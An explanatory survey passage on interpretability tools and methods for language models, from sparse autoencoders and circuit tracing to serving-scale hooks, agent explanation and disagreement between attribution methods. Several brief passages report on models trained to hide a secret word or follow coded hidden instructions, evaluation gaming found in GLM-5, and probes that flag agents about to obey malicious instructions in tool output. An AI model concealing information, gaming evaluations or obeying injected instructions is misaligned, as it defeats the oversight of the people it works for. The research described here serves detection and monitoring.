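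TransformerLens 3.0 also stopped processing weights by default, so its activations can differ from those in older versions. The old loader merged some of the model's steps and subtracted averages from some of the weights. For example, if a network multiplies an activation of 3 by 2 and then by 5, software can merge the two steps into one multiplication by 10. The result is still 30, but the intermediate 6 disappears. The processing left the model's predictions unchanged and simplified calculations such as how much each layer added to a logit. The migration guide gives such calculations as a reason to turn on the compatibility mode. Readers therefore need to know whether this mode was on to interpret a published activation value.

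### Finding and labelling features

A hook returns thousands of numbers that researchers still have to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued against studying neurons one at a time because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. On this view, researchers first have to learn a better set of units, called features.

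Poché and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. Split the model at a chosen layer, run many texts through the first part and save the activations.
2. Learn a set of features that recur in those activations.
3. Label each feature, usually from the texts in which it is most active.
4. Estimate how much each feature contributes to the output.

The usual tool for the second step is a sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. An encoder calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding patterns:

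$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, $d_j$ is the pattern for feature $j$, with its length fixed at 1, and $b$ and $c$ are learned constants. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of features at once, and nobody could interpret the result.

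The penalty also distorts the features. Suppose an activation contains a single pattern at strength 3, and $\lambda$ is 1. Assigning the true strength gives no error and a penalty of 3. Assigning 2.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5, a total of 2.75, so the autoencoder learns to assign 2.5. For a pattern at strength 0.4, the total is lowest at zero, so the pattern disappears from the explanation. Top-k autoencoders avoid the penalty by setting all but the $k$ most active features to zero, but someone has to choose $k$.

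For the third step, a library can show the texts that activate the feature most, list the vocabulary tokens most closely linked to it, or ask a language model to write a label. A label made from example texts describes what those texts have in common, but doesn't show that the feature affects the output. For the fourth step, which addresses that effect, Interpreto estimates a feature's importance from the gradient of the output with respect to the feature, either alone or multiplied by the feature's activation. This is gradient attribution applied to features instead of words.

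SAELens, a library maintained by David Chanin, covers the second step by training sparse autoencoders and measuring their quality. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features that others have trained. Its pages show a feature's label and the texts that activate it most, and users can amplify a feature to see how the model's output changes. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces an addition to SAELens with 16,000 artificial features, which lets developers compare autoencoders against a known answer.

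Interpreto's concept module covers all four steps. It uses NNsight to split the model and offers 15 ways to learn features, including several kinds of sparse autoencoder and older statistical methods. Poché and colleagues sketch how the module might help a developer whose emotion classifier keeps making mistakes. The word attributions look plausible, but the features suggest that the model has not separated "fear" from "sadness". The developer then discovers that two data sources number the emotions differently. The explanation only suggests where to look, but the developer can check the numbering directly.

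### Circuit tracing

A list of active features doesn't show how one led to another. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) published circuit tracing, a method for finding these connections. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. The transcoder's features therefore stand in for a step of the computation.

The method then draws an attribution graph for one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate output tokens, and the arrows show how strongly one node contributed to another. To make contributions add up, the method holds attention fixed at the pattern from this particular run. The input to a feature $t$ is then

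$$u_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node, $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ and $b_t$ is a constant. The last term, $e_t$, comes from everything that the transcoders failed to reproduce. A large $e_t$ means that the graph leaves much of the feature's activity unexplained.

One well-known graph traces how a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It shows a route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", although the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The paper reports that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it started the second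 line.

The original graphs don't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because the method fixes the attention pattern. The research group OpenMOSS has since added features for attention, and Lin and colleagues report that Neuronpedia can draw these fuller graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model.

An attribution graph describes exactly how a substitute network processes one prompt, but it is only a hypothesis about the original model. A researcher can test that hypothesis by suppressing or swapping a feature on the proposed route in the original model. If replacing the "Texas" feature with the "California" feature changes the answer to "Sacramento", that is good evidence that the original model uses that route for this question. Other questions about capitals would need separate tests.

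### Putting activations into words

Newer tools skip the list of features and use a second language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. One kind is the activation oracle, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The user's question to the oracle contains placeholder tokens, and the library adds the activations at those positions:

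$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Here $v$ is the activation given to the oracle and $h$ is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. The fraction rescales $v$ to the size of $h$ without changing its direction, so the oracle can handle activations of any size. Training used about a million examples, in which the oracle had to answer questions about a chatbot's instructions, classify a text, or predict the words before or after the ones whose activations it received.

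Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. Twenty of these models had learned to hint at a word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models followed secret instructions hidden in coded text, and the oracle scored 59%, only slightly above the best earlier method's 52%.

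However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reach a correct answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text. If the text is an angry letter and the oracle reports anger, the user may have learned nothing they couldn't have learned by reading the letter. This objection applies less to the hidden-word test, because the prompt alone did not reveal the word. But an oracle's report that a model has a secret goal still gives an auditor only a lead, and at 21% accuracy many such leads will be wrong.

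Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of this requirement. Their tool has two language models. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which they measure as the fraction of variance explained:

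$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula does not require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings survived the later training, so the fluent wording owes a lot to this first step. The score also applies to the text as a whole, so an activation can be rebuilt fairly well from a description that contains false statements. For example, when a passage is about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors are usually close to the right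 theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens.

They also tested whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour. At the end of the "grab it" line, the tool's text for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit and related words in the text to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When this edit was strong enough, it changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This is decent evidence that the descriptions are causally linked to the model's behaviour, but not that they translate its activations accurately.

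The tool's best result was helping to explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user's first language was really Russian. This led the team to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. These mismatched pairs would be convincing evidence even without the descriptions. Neuronpedia now hosts these autoencoders for several open-weight models, so outsiders can try them.

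### Does anyone need learned features?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and verbalising tools all require a second trained model, because researchers had concluded that neurons were too tangled to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish that view, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mostly wrong. Each neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

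Cammarata thinks that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things developed their responses in stages. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars turns out to respond to V-shaped outlines, which cats' faces and the fronts of cars share.

In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the rise is not a like-for-like improvement. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata agrees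 that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing and on how far into a neuron's weaker activations one looks.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic in November, avoids part of this dispute by looking at what neurons do to the output. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on texts about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it simply helps the model write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

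Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

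Neurons are also fairly useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons were generally better than a keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Given these findings, library users can often skip the second step of the concept pipeline. Interpreto already lets them treat neurons as features and go straight to labelling. This avoids the training and the reconstruction error, because neuron activations are the model's own values. Learned features are easier to justify where neurons are not available as units, as in the residual stream, or where a user needs a shorter explanation.

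The harder problem with explanations built from neurons may be their length. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, nobody could read that many labels to explain a single word.

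## Do the tools work on the largest models and on closed ones?

Researchers have mostly studied the insides of models much weaker than the best available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers in 2024. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores 25%. One reason is that large models need a lot of hardware. A model with 530 billion weights takes up about a terabyte of memory, so it needs more than a dozen of the 80-gigabyte graphics processors that well-equipped laboratories use.

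Findings from small models may not carry over to large ones. The UK AI Security Institute, which developed the vLLM-Lens library, cites research that found evaluation gaming in GLM-5, a model with about 750 billion weights, but not in smaller models.

### Split models and shared batches

Companies run large models with serving software, which handles requests from many users at once. The best-known open-source package is vLLM, which *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) calls the de facto industry standard. This software spreads a model over many processors, giving each one some of the layers (pipeline parallelism) or a slice of every layer (tensor parallelism). In tensor parallelism, the processors add up their partial results.

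Tensor parallelism can cause a library to record the wrong activations. If two processors contribute 1.2 and 0.5 to one number in the residual stream, the true activation is 1.7, but a hook that reads the first processor before the contributions are added records 1.2. Goodfire avoided this problem with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, by reading the residual stream only after the processors had combined their results, as its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains. In *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead let each processor save its own part with a label, so that software can join the parts later.

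Serving software also puts tokens from different users into one long list and processes them together. If three requests have five, three and four tokens, the list has 12 entries, and the seventh is the second token of the second request. The positions change when one request finishes and another joins. The software may also cut a long prompt into pieces and process them at different times. A library therefore has to look up which entries belong to which request at every step. If it gets this wrong, it explains one user's answer with activations from another user's prompt.

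Ordinary hooks also slow this software down. To save time, vLLM records the sequence of operations on the graphics processor once and replays it for each new token, and an ordinary Python hook interrupts the replay. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by steering the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its activations to shift its behaviour. Steering a single layer increased the average delay between tokens by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. The paper's own system, which builds the extra step into the recorded sequence, increased it by 1.2%.

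Some activations never reach the processor's main memory. Fast attention code calculates scores for how much each token attends to the others, uses them immediately and discards them. Blum and colleagues wrote a version that keeps only the scores above a threshold. This increased the delay between tokens by 4.9%, while calculating the scores a second time increased it by 22.7%.

Reading an activation can change it slightly. Processors often merge several operations and round the result only at the end, but a hook between two of them forces the processor to round earlier. In a test on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, Yu and colleagues found that most hook points left the output identical to the last bit, but hooks on two of the quantities used to calculate attention changed it when the model ran in the usual 16-bit precision. The differences are small, but someone who wants to reproduce an explanation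 exactly needs to know which hooks were active.

### vLLM-Lens and interp-engine

The UK AI Security Institute released vLLM-Lens in April 2026 to let researchers read and steer large models at close to normal speed. Its developers compared it with other libraries by generating 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older model with 30 billion weights, on one graphics processor. Each library saved one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without saving the residual stream.

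They also ran three lie-detection classifiers over 371 sample conversations on several larger models. With Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, this took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on four machines with four H100 processors each. Gemma 3 27B took just under two minutes on two processors.

The developers warn that they ran the comparison on the computer cluster where they had tuned their library, which may have favoured it. In a provisional test, an unreleased version of NNsight matched the speed of vLLM-Lens on one processor but was 1.9 times slower on four. vLLM-Lens also gives access only to the residual stream, so a researcher who wants to patch individual neurons has to extend it or use another library.

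Neuronpedia's interp-engine, released in August 2026, also runs on vLLM by default but covers more of the network, with 34 hook points that have the same names in every supported architecture, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports that its throughput on DeepSeek-V4-Flash is over 40 times that of Hugging Face Transformers. In a demonstration of one interpretability method on that model, it finished about seven times sooner. Because speed-ups depend so heavily on the workload, users should test a library on their own task.

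Neuronpedia's team compared interp-engine's outputs for more than 50 models with those of other interpretability libraries and Hugging Face Transformers. Lin reports that the comparison exposed several wrong outputs in the other libraries, which the team helped to fix. This accuracy check may be the more important result for standardisation. The team published the comparison scripts, so other developers can run the same checks.

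### Borrowing a large model

Researchers without a cluster can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation. NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared hardware. When a user writes an experiment in NNsight and adds `remote=True`, the library sends the steps to NDIF. The service runs them inside the model and returns only the results the user asked to save.

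Running the experiment next to the model avoids moving activations over the internet. In activation patching, for example, the service can calculate the difference between two logits and send back only that number. Many users can share a copy of the model because each experiment's edits apply only to its own run. In tests on models with up to 66 billion weights, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that the remote service added a roughly constant delay, and that it was faster than a dedicated machine for models with 3 billion weights or more. They also ran a pilot with Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF supports gradients, whereas vLLM is built only for forward passes.

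### Cheap and expensive operations

The cost of looking inside a large model depends mostly on what one does with the activations. A probe is a small classifier that detects one property, such as whether a statement is a lie, from an activation $h$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

If $h$ has 5,000 numbers, this takes about 5,000 multiplications per token. A sparse autoencoder with 250,000 features needs 1.25 billion just to work out which features are active. Blum and colleagues measured what such additions cost on models that were serving requests:

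| Operation during serving | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Nine monitoring and steering methods, including probes | 1.84% less throughput on average |
| Sparse autoencoder on one layer | 2.6–9.1% longer between tokens |
| Sparse autoencoders on five layers | 13.5–42.8% longer between tokens |

The models in the first row had between 8 and 123 billion weights. Autoencoders also take memory that the server would otherwise use for more requests. On a 70-billion-weight Llama model, five autoencoders occupied 11.5 gigabytes on each of four processors.

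Saving too many activations at once can slow a model down considerably, because the link between the graphics processor and the rest of the computer has limited capacity. The library by Yu and colleagues slowed ordinary batch work by only 0.4–6.8%. But when it saved activations from all 325 hook points while a model read prompts, the stage that produces data fastest, processing took about seven to eight times as long. In such cases, users can choose to let the model slow down or to drop some of the data.

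Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more computing resources than running one. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Goodfire collected activations from one layer on 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the collection would have taken almost a year. Modified serving software processed 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight processors, so ten such machines finished in six hours. This speed was possible partly because the model only processed existing text, which it can do many tokens at a time. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes. Activations from 60 layers would fill about 2 petabytes.

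Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope projects show how much computation and storage a full set of tools requires. The first, *Gemma Scope* (2024), used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Its successor covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion weights. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the first, and that the trained tools have over a trillion weights in total, more than ten times as many as all the Gemma 3 models combined, even counting the basic and chat versions separately.

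The demands of circuit analysis across layers grow even faster. A cross-layer transcoder, which Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, has features that read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. A 20-layer model has 210 such pairs of layers, and a 40-layer model has 820. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to keep the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers. The release includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights. For the larger ones, it includes single-layer transcoders and tools that cover four selected layers.

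A well-funded outsider can now run probes on a trillion-parameter open model in minutes and train an autoencoder for one of its layers overnight. Learning a complete set of features for such a model would be a much larger project.

### What each level of access allows

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that commercial services provide neither activations nor gradients, so the tools above cannot run on most of the strongest models. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* (July 2026) cites a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which 84 of the top 150 language models had open weights, but only one of the top ten did.

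| What an outsider can obtain | What this makes possible | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Changing the prompt and comparing the answers | Exact attribution scores for a given answer, and all gradient and activation methods |
| Text and token probabilities | Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values with numerical scores | All gradient and activation methods |
| Activations and gradients | Also integrated gradients, patching, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing | Tracing outputs to training data, unless the developer also shares the data |

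A user who sees only the model's text can estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question repeatedly. If a model answers "refuse" 30% of the time, about 84 runs give an estimate with a standard error of five percentage points. Occlusion on a 20-word prompt needs 21 versions of the prompt and over 1,700 runs. This approach fails for long answers, because the model may never write the same 50 words twice. The user must instead use a similarity measure, as SHAP does, and the scores partly reflect that measure.

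Token probabilities solve this problem only if the service will score an answer the user supplies, as Captum's method requires. Probabilities for only the words the service generates are not enough, because a changed prompt may produce different words.

The barrier to using these tools on closed models is commercial rather than technical. Anthropic has run circuit tracing and natural language autoencoders on its own closed models, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer remote experiments like NDIF's without revealing their weights. Until they do, customers must rely on the vendor even to tell them which model they are explaining. In February 2026, members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), a UK forum on AI in finance, discussed how little control firms have over vendors' changes to models, which often come at short notice. A bank's attribution may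 therefore describe a model that the vendor has since replaced.

### Explaining an agent

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system and using the results to decide what to do next. Suppose an agent handles an insurance claim in 40 model calls. It reads the policy, looks up the claimant, misreads a date and recommends withholding payment. Attribution on the last call may point to a note the agent wrote at step 12. To find out where the note came from, someone has to explain step 12 as well, and then perhaps a database result from step 9.

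Explaining the whole run at once is difficult for a different reason. A perturbation method would change a word in the original request and rerun the agent. With 100 altered requests, that means about 4,000 model calls, and the agent may take different steps each time. Its tools may also have real effects, so 100 reruns could send 100 payments. Developers need a simulated copy of the tools, or they have to explain only individual steps.

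The steps also need a record outside the model. TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain* argues that explaining the model is not enough, because firms must also know which systems an agent used, what it did and where a person intervened. The writer works for UiPath, which sells software for coordinating agents, but the point holds. If the claimant's date of birth was wrong in the database, a perfect explanation of the model would not correct it.

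Most explanation tools for agents focus on the moment when the model chooses a tool. Kiji Inspector, an open-source library from the software company Dataiku, collects activations at the token where the model commits to its choice. *Explaining AI agent decisions with the kiji inspector* (Hapke and Cardozo, 2026) describes how the library first trains a sparse autoencoder on these activations. The library then compares pairs of similar requests that need different tools, such as asking for a product's version number and asking to change it. Features that differ between the two requests may have determined the choice. A language model labels these features, and a further test checks whether each label identifies the words that activate the feature.

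Hapke and Cardozo report cases where an agent picked the right tool for the wrong reason, which a test of its behaviour alone would have missed. But a feature that differs between two requests may reflect only their wording, so the method also includes experiments that remove features, according to the project's PyPI page, *Kiji Inspector*. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that use tools unnecessarily. It looks for a built-in bias towards calling tools, then adjusts the relevant features to counteract it.

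### Who uses these tools in production?

IBM's vLLM-Hook is a plug-in for monitoring and steering models that run on vLLM. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes examples of detecting hallucinations and ranking documents. One probe for agents estimates, before the model acts, whether its next step will follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Yu and colleagues found that the first version made users wait 10 to 15 times as long for the first token, even at one request per second. The new version works with vLLM's recorded sequences. Ko and colleagues say it adds only a small delay, but they still advise developers to use as few hooks as possible.

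IBM says that several businesses use vLLM-Hook and names one, the start-up KRNEL. IBM's more detailed example, of a bank whose assistant confuses the bank's products with a rival's, is hypothetical. Kiji Inspector is at an earlier stage. According to its PyPI page, the project has a pre-release version, is "under heavy active development" and requires changes to vLLM itself for some local experiments.

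Barclays has come closer to a use that a regulator might care about. *Beyond the Black Box*, by two of its analysts (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), proposed using sparse autoencoders and related methods on financial language models, and acknowledged that such methods were not yet widely adopted. Their next paper, summarised in gentic.news' *SAEs predict agent tool failures*, describes two probes that run before an agent acts. One predicts whether the agent needs a tool, and the other sorts the planned action into three levels of risk. They tested the probes on two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. In October 2026, *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) called the bank's system a "research setup", so the work is not evidence that Barclays monitors live agents this way.

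Access may be the main obstacle. Posting on the forum Hacker News as a co-author of the 2025 paper, ashater said that the financial industry mostly used closed vendor models that were very hard to validate or interpret, and that the team was pushing for open-weight ones.

The clearest case of large-scale use is a company running probes on its own model. According to Blum and colleagues, Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse. They also report that Anthropic has evaluated a cascade on real traffic, which runs more elaborate probes only on suspicious requests. These systems need little enough computation to run all the time because they produce a score instead of an explanation. If Gemini blocked a request, the user would need another method to find out what in it had raised the score.

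## Do different libraries and methods give the same explanation?

Suppose two consultants explain why the bank's model refused Bob a loan. One reports that his income counted most against him, and the other reports that his postcode did. Both can be right, depending on why they disagree. One may have used faulty code, or they may have used different methods, or the same method with different settings. They may also have examined two copies of the model that differ only because of chance in training.

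### The same method in two libraries

Once a user has fixed the model, the output to explain and the baseline, the integrated gradients formula has one correct answer, and libraries should differ only in how closely they approximate it. In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) compared the implementations in two libraries, Captum and Zennit. They trained a network to recognise right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, and it classified 97% of unseen heart recordings correctly. They then used both libraries to explain its predictions for 443 recordings, with 50 steps and a baseline of zero in each case.

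To compare the results they used a rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and looks only at their order. If there are $n$ items, and $d_i$ is the difference between item $i$'s positions in the two rankings, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The score is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Swapping the top two of four items gives 0.8. The two libraries' rankings averaged −0.14, and none of the 443 recordings reached 0.5. The libraries agreed somewhat better on the highest-ranked 5% of points, with roughly four in ten on both lists.

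Cardiologists recognise this condition by an M-shaped wave. In the example that Peter and colleagues print, only Zennit's scores highlight it. Captum could still be right, because the network may have relied on another part of the recording. In that case, Zennit's explanation would be medically sensible but unfaithful to the network. Peter and colleagues do not trace the cause of the disagreement. One library may have a bug, or the two may differ in a setting that wasn't matched, such as whether they explain a logit or a probability. A sensible next step would be to compare the sum of each library's scores with the change in output.

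The other four methods (saliency, occlusion, feature ablation and deconvolution) gave identical explanations across libraries when the settings matched. Peter and colleagues conclude only that an explanation can depend on the library. They tested too few methods to say how often it does, and their network processed heart signals rather than text.

Language-model libraries have also had problems, some caused by the software they are built on. Dumas reports that in version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers package, the layers of Llama and Qwen models began to return their activations directly instead of inside a tuple, a kind of list. Many interpretability experiments then went wrong without any error message. For example, a researcher might run ten prompts at once with code that takes item 0 of a layer's output. Before the update, item 0 held the activations for all ten prompts. Afterwards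 it held only those for the first prompt, and the program could continue with a tenth of the data.

The nnterp library caught the change on the first day because it checks the shape of the activations whenever it loads a model. When TransformerLens stopped rescaling weights by default, however, the activations changed in value but not in shape, so only a comparison with reference outputs would have revealed the difference.

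### Undeclared settings

Early work on image classifiers showed that changing an attribution method's settings can change its explanation. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the settings of seven methods and found that LIME could give a different explanation when only the random seed changed. Occlusion's results depended on the size of the grey patch used to cover part of the image. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map, because covering so little of the ball hardly affected the classifier. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. A user explaining a model's response to a long prompt has the same problem when deciding whether to remove words, sentences or paragraphs.

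Bansal and colleagues also found that this sensitivity barely affected the average accuracy of explanations over a whole dataset, which is the figure papers usually report. A new setting can improve some explanations and worsen others without changing the average, so Bob can't use the average to judge whether the one explanation he gets is accurate.

Settings matter at least as much for methods for analysing the internals of language models. Circuit discovery is an automated search for the few connections in a network that carry out a particular task. The software estimates the effect of patching each connection, combines the estimates over many prompts and keeps the connections with the highest scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied it to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model, where the task was to name a year later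 than the one in the prompt.

One configuration found a circuit of 28 connections. Méloux and colleagues then changed two options, taking the median of the estimates instead of the sum and patching in activations from an altered prompt instead of average activations. The resulting circuit had ten connections, only three of which were in the first one. Yet the two circuits matched the full model about equally well, each giving a different answer from it on about a fifth of the prompts. A user who saw only one circuit and its error rate could not have known that the other existed.

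The circuit found also depends on the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues randomly resampled their sets of prompts 100 times and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. On average, the two circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Better approximations would help only partly, because even when they measured each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2, it varied a lot from prompt to prompt. Their tasks were simple, though, and their measure counts all connections equally, so the most important connections may be stable even if the others change.

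*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces an algorithm that makes the discovered circuit vary less between samples of prompts, but rephrasing a prompt still changes the circuit substantially. The paper attributes this to the models and to how researchers define a single task. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing had less effect, with an overlap of 80%, so the size of the effect is unsettled. If a model uses different connections for different wordings, both circuits are correct and no choice of settings will make them match.

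Even finding out which settings work for training-data attribution takes a lot of compute. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) used 50 separately retrained models to judge the settings in each of its experiments.

### Methods that answer different questions

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation tools, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Few minded if the scores differed in size, since the methods use different scales. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against.

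Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. The methods disagreed severely on text, where the task was to explain how an older type of neural network sorted news stories by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the 11 top-ranked words had the same position in both rankings.

This measure is strict. Suppose two methods pick the same 11 words in the same order, except that one method puts the other's last word first. Every word is then in a different position, so the agreement is 0%, even though the rank correlation is 0.5. But the methods in the study also often chose different words. On photographs, by contrast, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large regions of the image.

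In a separate online study of how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for a model that predicted whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool, would rate a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. When participants saw a conflict, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option. About a third of the reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that an explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which favours the more plausible explanation whether or not it is faithful to the model.

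The paper's headline figure of 86% comes from 14 participants who had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Twelve of them described an arbitrary rule for resolving the conflicts or no way of resolving them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

Later work on large language models has found similar conflicts. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses attribution to judge whether a model's written explanations fit its answers. LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same candidate explanations for 10,880 commonsense questions, and they agreed on the top one only about 20% of the time. Training a model to score better on the LIME-based measure brought little improvement on the one based on integrated gradients, and vice versa. If both methods were noisy measurements of the same underlying quantity, improvement on one should have carried over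 to the other.

The practical effect of disagreement between methods depends on how many of the ranked factors someone uses. In a credit-risk example from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important factors overall, but LIME's top factor, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A bank would therefore give its regulator a similar list of ten factors with either method, but a different answer if it named only the top one.

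Zhang and colleagues explain conflicts between explanation methods by showing that eight common ones, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, can be described as simple approximations of the model around one input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they consider and how they penalise errors in the approximation, so "good" in "not very good" could count for or against the prediction, depending on the method.

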